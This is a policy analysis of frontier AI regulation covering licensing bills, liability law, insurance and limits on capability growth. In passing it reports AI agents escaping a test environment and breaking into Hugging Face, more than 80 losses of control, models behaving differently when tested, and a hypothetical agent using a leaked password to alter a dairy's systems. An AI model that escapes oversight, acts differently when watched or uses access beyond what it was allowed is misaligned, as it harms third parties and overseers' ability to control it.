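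Ten days later, on 12 June, the government stopped a release anyway, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). The directive included no specific details of the security concern (Reuters, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

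The directive relied on export control law. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the directive reached Anthropic's staff. But an export rule is a poor substitute for a safety rule, because an American citizen can misuse a model too. Even two members of Congress who want a compulsory shutdown mechanism for AI wrote that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*).

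On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models at first to a small group of users vetted by the government. According to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*, OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said that such vetting should not become permanent. The same day, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after they had lasted 18 days.

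The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Both are right about the effect, since companies changed their releases to satisfy officials. But nobody outside can say exactly what the rules are. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

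A president probably cannot turn this into a general licensing requirement without Congress. In its *Executive action alert*, the consulting firm EY expects that mandatory clearance would need legislation, except for rules on government purchases.

### The three bills in Congress

As of December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals for frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to keep dangerous models off the market.

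| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Representative Trahan |
| What a developer needs before release | Approval | Compliance with standards set by the government | No approval, and no binding federal standards to meet |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
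| How the government can stop a release | By withholding approval | By a block from the Commerce Secretary, or an emergency order | By blocking a dangerous model |

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In practice, developers would wait for official consent either way, but a statute would give that consent a clear legal basis, and a developer that disagreed could ask a court whether the agency had followed the law. Under the present arrangement, OpenAI's restriction was formally its own choice, so it had little to challenge.

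The SAFE draft comes close to a licence in practice. Its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external use, so it would cover models that a release licence misses. It would also make developers liable for some harm and allow limits on growth in capability. It differs from MONITOR mainly when testing is unfinished on the planned release date. MONITOR would make the developer wait, while under SAFE the Commerce Secretary would apparently have to intervene.

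SAFE's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the standards would apply from September 2028. Until then, the government could act only in emergencies, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as cases of "serious and immediate danger".

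The July version of the FRONTIER Act let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained. The revised bill lets the government block a release but sets no binding standards. Unless the regulator published its criteria, a developer could learn the limit only when the government enforced it. In that respect, FRONTIER might preserve more of current practice than MONITOR would.

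### What an imperfect test implies

Any of these bills would depend on tests that make mistakes. Suppose 100 models apply for approval and 5 are dangerous. They might meet the definition of catastrophic risk in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest:

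- Dangerous models blocked: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- Safe models blocked: 0.10 × 95 = 9.5
- Dangerous models released: 5 − 4 = 1

The agency blocks 13 or 14 models, and only about 30 percent of those are dangerous. The test still helps a great deal, because the share of released models that are dangerous falls from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent.

The agency can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which a model fails. The error rates below are invented, but every real test involves the same kind of choice.

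| Bar | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Dangerous blocked | Safe blocked | Dangerous released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 4.75 | 28.5 | 0.25 |

Moving from the lenient bar to the middle one stops one more dangerous model and blocks about 8 more safe ones. Moving from the middle bar to the strict one stops only 0.75 more dangerous models on average and blocks 19 more safe ones, or about 25 for each dangerous model stopped. The move to the strict bar is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 25 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That is surely true of a model that could help kill thousands of people but not of one that sometimes gives bad tax advice, so an agency should set a separate bar for each risk.

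The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the agency does after a failed test. If it permanently refused release, a strict bar would be very harmful. If it required another month of testing, or allowed release only to vetted users, it could reasonably set a much stricter bar.

The share of refusals that are correct also depends on which models the law covers. If it covered only the most capable models, and 20 in 100 of those were dangerous, the middle test would block 24, of which 16 would be dangerous. Two in three refusals would then be correct, instead of fewer than one in three.

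Resubmissions could undo much of this. A dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing the middle test. If its developer applies three times with only trivial changes, and the errors are independent, the model has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least once. The agency should carry an earlier failure over to the next application unless the developer can show that it has fixed the problem.

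### Weak measurement and powerful applicants

Nobody knows the real error rates of safety testing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that researchers can't yet say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It argues for licensed private verifiers, which it says would attract money and talent to the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says an approval requirement has force only if the government's testers can keep up with every release. It adds that, with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

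The 1962 drug law demanded well-controlled studies even though many drug trials were poor at the time, and the demand helped to improve them. But researchers can observe a drug's effect on patients directly, whereas they can't stage a real biological attack to test an AI model. A model, unlike a drug, may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An agency should therefore start with risks that it can test for reasonably well. Cyberattacks are the obvious candidate. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the June order's classified benchmark already provides part of what a compulsory system would need.

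Another objection, made by the conservative think tank AEI in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, is that licensing could protect large companies from new competitors. That is a good reason to exempt developers below the frontier, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to apply for a license. Large companies also don't all seem to expect licensing to help them, since Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies are among the largest, had reservations about the May proposal.

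The regulator's dependence on companies for expertise seems more dangerous. The FAA delegated much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and Boeing staff misled the agency about a new flight-control system. The White House task force risks the same problem. Its chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Placing government evaluators inside companies, as SAFE proposes, would give officials their own view of the evidence. The evaluators might come to sympathise with the people they work beside, so the agency should rotate them, as American bank regulators do with resident examiners.

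### Political abuse, delay and foreign rivals

A government that controls a company's main source of revenue can ask for favours. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration could begin with reasonable safety conditions and later restrict speech. It points to the Chinese government's control over what AI products may output.

Drug approval shows that political interference is a real danger. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to allow sales of an emergency contraceptive without a prescription to girls of all ages. A federal judge reversed the secretary's decision in 2013, calling it politically motivated. The judge could do so because the law required reasons and the FDA's scientists had written theirs down, but the reversal still took more than a year.

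But this objection applies more strongly to the present arrangement than to a licensing law. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August, when the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, lawmakers were criticising its strategy as "ad-hoc". A good statute would limit officials to published safety criteria, require written reasons for every refusal and allow a quick appeal. It couldn't prevent all pressure, but it would make improper demands easier to prove.

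How long approval takes depends partly on the regulator's funding. In the late 1980s the FDA took more than two years on average to approve a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and its usual target is now ten months, or six for urgent cases. Even six months would be too slow for AI if a developer replaces its best model twice a year. But the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the application, partly because it had discussed the trials with the makers for months beforehand. Evaluators who followed a model through training could save time in the same way. A 30-day limit on reviews, extendable once for a stated reason, looks feasible for a handful of developers.

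Delaying a release can also reduce safety. A model that finds software flaws helps hospitals and banks repair them, so withholding it from everyone leaves these institutions exposed to attack. Conditional approval avoids this by letting defenders use the model first, much as the June order intends.

Stratfor warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign markets. The June directive was especially likely to have these effects because it specifically cut off foreign customers. A licence would treat domestic and foreign customers alike, and it could also apply to foreign models sold in the United States. If foreign rivals were six months behind, a 30-day review would use up about a sixth of the American lead, and a ten-month review would use up all of it.

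Refusing to license an American model with dangerous abilities would not stop people from downloading a foreign open-weight model with the same abilities. But if the foreign model is still six months away, governments and companies could use those six months to prepare their defences.

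## Making developers liable for harm

A licensing agency has to assess a model before its release. Liability law leaves that assessment to the developer, which pays compensation if the model causes harm. The prospect of costly judgments and settlements gives developers a reason to be careful, according to Lawfare, and courts can apply this pressure without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. The strength of this pressure depends on what victims have to prove and whether the developer can afford to pay them.

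### What an injured person must prove

In the earlier example, the Lyon firm's ordering agent, built on the Californian model, used a leaked password to enter a dairy's system and lower its prices. Suppose the agent also changed a setting on a pasteuriser, and hot milk burned a worker. If the worker sues the Californian developer, the outcome depends heavily on the legal standard.

| Standard | What the worker must prove, besides the burns | What the developer could reply |
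| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused the burns | It tested the model as carefully as its competitors do |
| Product liability | The model was defective, and the defect caused the burns | The model is not a product, or the fault lay in the Lyon firm's tools |
| Strict liability | The model caused the burns | Something else caused them |

Negligence is hard to prove because most of the evidence is inside the company. The worker would need test results and internal messages, and an expert to interpret them. The developer has a stronger defense if it matched its competitors' practice, but it can still lose. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

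Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If the steering of a new car locks, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part. Similarly, if a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A model that entered a dairy's system with somebody else's password would probably meet this test. The jury could still decide for the developer, so this looks like a sensible compromise between negligence and strict liability.

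Product liability does not formally require proof of carelessness, but it can require something close to it. Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, someone who alleges a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The worker might have to show that the developer could have trained the model not to use passwords it finds. Whether American law treats a model as a product is also unsettled. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a template bill for states that would settle this by defining frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model.

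Courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would extend strict liability to frontier models, but only for catastrophic harm, so it would not help the worker. Victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence or a defect. According to the institute's summary, a developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by anyone's version of the model.

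Another problem for the dairy is that it lost only money, and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence and product liability cases. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses sue in negligence for income they had lost after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Much of the damage that agents do may be purely financial too.

### Proposals in Congress

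The draft SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors released on 2 December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this an ambitious liability regime. Such a rule fits the example well because neither the dairy nor its worker had a contract with the developer, and nobody had told the agent to break in.

The rule would work less well for biological weapons. If a terrorist asks for help with a pathogen and the model gives it, the user, at least, arguably intended the action, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts. The rule would also be weaker if developers could escape liability by showing that they took reasonable care, because victims would then face much the same difficulty as under negligence.

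SAFE would also impose civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than to victims. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says the proposal would set minimum protections and let states adopt stronger ones.

Other members of Congress have similar plans. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Trahan had drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. The senators' plan would cover the terrorist's case more clearly than SAFE's wording does.

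### California's suit against OpenAI

California is already testing existing law in court. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint relies on two laws much older than SB 53. One forbids unfair competition, which in California includes misleading business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The other covers public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with the rights of the whole community, such as polluting a river. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

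The complaint emphasizes foreseeability. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, ran them in a flawed test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. Pointing to other labs may not help OpenAI much in court, because if every lab knows about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

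The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the alleged conduct. None of this would directly compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. The suit is undecided, and such cases can take many years. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for the public nuisance of lead paint in homes, and the case settled for $305 million in 2019.

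### The two European directives

The EU planned two directives on liability and adopted only one. The Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people suing for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

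The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

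The burned worker could therefore sue the Lyon firm as the manufacturer and, if the model itself was defective, the Californian developer as the maker of a component. Each would be liable for the full amount. The developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence.

The dairy cannot claim under the directive, because only individuals can, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. The directive also does not cover discrimination, so an applicant ranked unfairly by the Lyon firm's hiring tool would need to rely on another law. It would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, even if the victim had been an individual, because it does not make a company liable for a product the company has not yet supplied to anyone.

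The withdrawn directive might have filled part of this gap, but less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because its rules on disclosing evidence would have applied only to high-risk systems, and an ordering agent is not one. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed with Benifei the gaps left by the withdrawal, amid renewed calls for European legislation on AI liability. For now, businesses harmed by an agent must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

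Individuals may also have to wait, because the new rules apply only to products supplied after 9 December. If a member state misses the deadline, victims there generally can't invoke the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Harms larger than the developer's assets

Even perfect liability rules can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has assets of $10 billion:

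- Expected harm: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year
- Expected payment: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

The developer bears only a tenth of the expected harm. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and halves the risk. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth its cost to society. But it reduces the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, so a developer that thinks only of its profits won't buy it. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not change this, because the developer still couldn't pay more than its assets are worth.

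The incentive is even weaker when victims have trouble proving their case. If they have an even chance of showing that the model contributed to the disaster, the expected payment falls to $50 million. This is a concern with biological weapons because an attacker might have used several models as well as textbooks, and the developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people asked it.

One response is to make someone else pay the rest. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would let victims hold a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The committee's text of the bill defines deployers broadly enough to include the Lyon firm and the supermarket chain. They would therefore have good reason to check whether their supplier could pay its debts. But this mostly helps with moderate harms, because a supermarket chain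 couldn't pay $90 billion either.

### Compulsory insurance and near misses

Legislators could require developers to insure against the damage they cannot pay for. With $90 billion of cover, the insurer and the developer together would bear the whole expected harm. If the insurer charged safer developers a lower premium, the developer would recover the $300 million it spent on the precaution. The insurer would also want to inspect the developer's safeguards before setting a price.

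That much insurance would be hard to find. With $20 billion of cover, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer only $150 million, and they would need $50 billion of cover to break even. American nuclear power has had a special insurance scheme since 1957. About $16 billion is available for an accident, mostly from a pool that all reactor owners must pay into, and Congress decides who pays for any damage beyond that. AI developers could form a similar pool, but it would have far fewer contributors.

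Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium. An insurer that put the annual risk at 0.1 percent would charge about $90 million a year for $90 billion of cover, before its own costs, while one that put it at 3 percent would charge $2.7 billion. In a competitive market, the most optimistic insurer might then win the most business, and it would be the least likely to demand safeguards. Government could provide the cover instead, but it would have to estimate the same risk.

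Another proposal would make developers pay more for smaller incidents, because a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay for all the harm. The Institute for Law & AI, discussing California's failed SB 1047, argues that developers should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Courts could impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish and deter.

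In the example, expected harm exceeds expected payment by $900 million a year. If a revealing near miss happens once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $9 billion per near miss would close the gap, and the developer could just about pay them. If near misses happen only once every twenty years, the damages would have to be $18 billion, which is more than the company has. The method therefore works only for dangers that usually produce several near misses before a catastrophe.

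A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would allow only $45 million for an incident that caused $5 million of damage. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that was likely to result as well as the actual harm, but a ratio of 1,800 to one would be hard to justify. A near miss with no victim may produce no lawsuit. Huge damages would also give developers more reason to hide near misses, so this proposal needs compulsory incident reports to work.

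### Liability compared with rules set in advance

Liability has a large advantage over regulation because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, which usually knows the most about its model. A developer that expects to pay for harm can choose whichever safeguard works best, whereas a regulator that required the wrong one might not notice for years. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe rather than what the rules require.

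But lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its model. An internal study showing a 20-point uplift for biological weapons would be damaging evidence in court, and a company that never ran one would have no such study to disclose. A legal duty to test removes this incentive to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan accepts that changing liability rules could not fix all of tort law's weaknesses as a way to govern AI.

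The two approaches also divide the costs differently. Under a safety rule, the developer pays for the precautions that the rule requires, and victims bear any harm that still occurs. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both. That seems fairer to people who never chose to use the model, but it could discourage useful models. Suppose a model brings society $30 billion in benefits, of which the developer earns $5 billion, and causes $8 billion in expected harm. Society gains from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 billion. The Institute for Law & AI correctly replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but developers do not receive all the benefits they create. Negligence avoids this problem because a careful developer does not have to pay for the harm, but victims then bear it themselves.

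Courts are slow, as the lead paint case shows. A developer that discounts future costs at 8 percent a year would value a $1 billion payment due in 19 years at about $230 million today, unless the court added interest. Liability can still influence a company long before any judgment if its managers expect to lose, but it gives courts few ways to stop a dangerous release that is days away.

Liability seems better than detailed rules for moderate, traceable harms like the worker's burns. It is too weak for catastrophes, because the developer can't pay for the damage and the victims can't be compensated for their deaths. The law needs compulsory tests and safeguards for those cases, with liability as a supplement. Regulation can also support liability, since documents that a regulator requires may later help victims prove their case.

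### Safe harbours

Developers complain that nobody can tell them in advance how much care is enough. A safe harbour addresses this by protecting a company from some lawsuits if it meets specified conditions. The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect developers in this way if they publish their training data sources, test methods, known failures and the standing instructions they give their models. VentureBeat reports that developers would have to update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw, and would lose the protection if they missed the deadline or acted recklessly. The protection would cover only professional use. A doctor who relied on a bad AI-generated treatment plan would still be liable to the patient.

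That bargain is reasonable where a trained professional can use the published information to catch mistakes, but much less so for catastrophes, whose victims never see the documents. Illinois SB 3444, a bill that OpenAI supported, would protect frontier developers from liability even when a model helped cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. In the earlier calculation, the expected payment for a developer that met those conditions would fall from $100 million to nothing.

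A safe harbour that required good safeguards as well as reports would be better, but legislators would need standards to base it on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress gave companies immunity for meeting today's standards, it would also remove much of their reason to exceed them.

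A weaker form of protection would avoid most of this. American courts traditionally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. Congress could go a little further and spare compliant developers from punitive damages, but still let victims recover their losses. A developer that ignored the standards could face strict liability. The worker in the example would then have to prove carelessness only if the developer first proved that it had met the standards.

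## Limiting or banning further growth in capability

Because a licensing agency judges models one at a time, it could approve a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, without anyone deciding how capable AI should become. Other proposals would limit how fast or how far AI capabilities advance. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who measures it | At the limit | Check on cheating |
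| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's delay | Time | Anthropic | Training waits at least six weeks | None required |
| California SB 27 | Share of compute spent on AI research; time since a model last changed | The developer | Research must use less compute, or older models | Independent verification of the developer's reports from October 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth of capabilities, or of inputs such as compute | The government | Growth must stay within the bound | Government evaluators inside the company |
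| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other measures | Each developer | Development stops until monitoring improves | None proposed |
| Ban on AI that builds better AI | How much of the research AI does without people | Not settled | Prohibition | Not settled |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ability compared with people's | A new federal agency | Prohibition and destruction of the system | Monitoring at every stage; up to 20 years in prison |

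### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the announcement that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

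The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have very little effect on the pace of AI. In its model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this a slight underestimate.

A six-week pause in pretraining can set Anthropic back by only a few days, because its researchers keep running experiments and the January run can use whatever they learn. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If it would have made their research 6 percent faster (an invented figure), they lose 0.06 × 42 days, or about two and a half days of work.

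That estimate doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. If the weights become much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and so can OpenAI, which paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

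### Limits on AI research

A "waiting period" would slow research more directly. A company that finishes a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept it up throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait has more effect than a single six-week pause because it recurs with every new model. These figures are very uncertain, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement.

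California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would impose a waiting period and cap the share of a developer's compute that may go to frontier research. Both measures would start in April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill leaves the cap's percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

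Suppose the cap lets a company use at most 30 percent of its chips for research. A company with 100,000 chips that now uses 60,000 for research would have to halve that number. But if it bought another 100,000 chips to serve customers, it could use 60,000 for research again. A percentage cap therefore slows a growing company only temporarily, unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, list several ways around it. Models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from the waiting period, and a new small model may be better than the older large ones a company could still use. A start-up could do research with the newest models and pass the results back to the models' developer. Developers would choose how to count their compute, and independent verification would only begin 18 months after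 the cap. That last gap looks the easiest to close, because an auditor can check chip records without having to judge what a model can do.

The draft SAFE AI Act would give the federal government a broader power to limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development, and to require human oversight. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as built to adapt as the technology changes. A flexible power suits that aim better than a number in a statute, which would soon be out of date.

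The regulator would still have to choose whether to limit capability itself or inputs such as training compute. Inputs are easier to measure, but limiting them does not set a fixed limit on capability. If a developer could increase its training compute by only 50 percent a year, but training methods became three times as efficient over that year, its next model could match one trained by the old methods with 4.5 times the compute. A cap on all research compute works somewhat better, because researchers need compute to find more efficient methods.

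### A limit measured by perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

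Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity as a yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data.

Suppose a model reads four new tokens, and just before each one it had given the correct token a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is:

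(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4)^(−1/4) = 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

The model's perplexity was 2.8, meaning that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

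Pachocki proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On OpenAI's own unpublished code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and The Rupture Brief reports that models began to resolve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

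Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains.

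Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as useful. Even an honest developer would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although its prediction is no better. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not difficult, and they are probably right. An outside tester could measure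 loss per character on the same text for every company. The text would have to stay secret, because a developer with access to it could train its model to do badly on that text alone.

Loss still has some use. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it much better than compute for setting limits, because it captures gains in efficiency. Kaplan would track it together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all four at once, especially with outside evaluators on site. OpenAI's two essays include no outside check, which is a serious omission in an agreement among competitors.

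### A ban on AI that builds better AI

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants the next Congress to give priority to a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Such a ban needs a definition, because companies have used AI in AI research for years, for instance to write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to stop only the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and proposes the waiting period as a workable line.

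Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measures a regulator could track, such as how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and where compute goes. Human oversight is easy to fake. If an engineer approves 500 changes by AI agents in an eight-hour day, each gets less than a minute, but the company can still report that a person approved every one. An inspector could insert a few faulty changes and count how many the engineer catches, which would detect fake oversight better than any written rule about keeping people involved.

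### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have also proposed the most severe bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

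The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors do not explain in their summary how the agency would find a secret training run. Frontier training needs large data centres, which are hard to hide, but a company could conceal what it runs in them, so the agency would rely heavily on inspections and whistleblowers.

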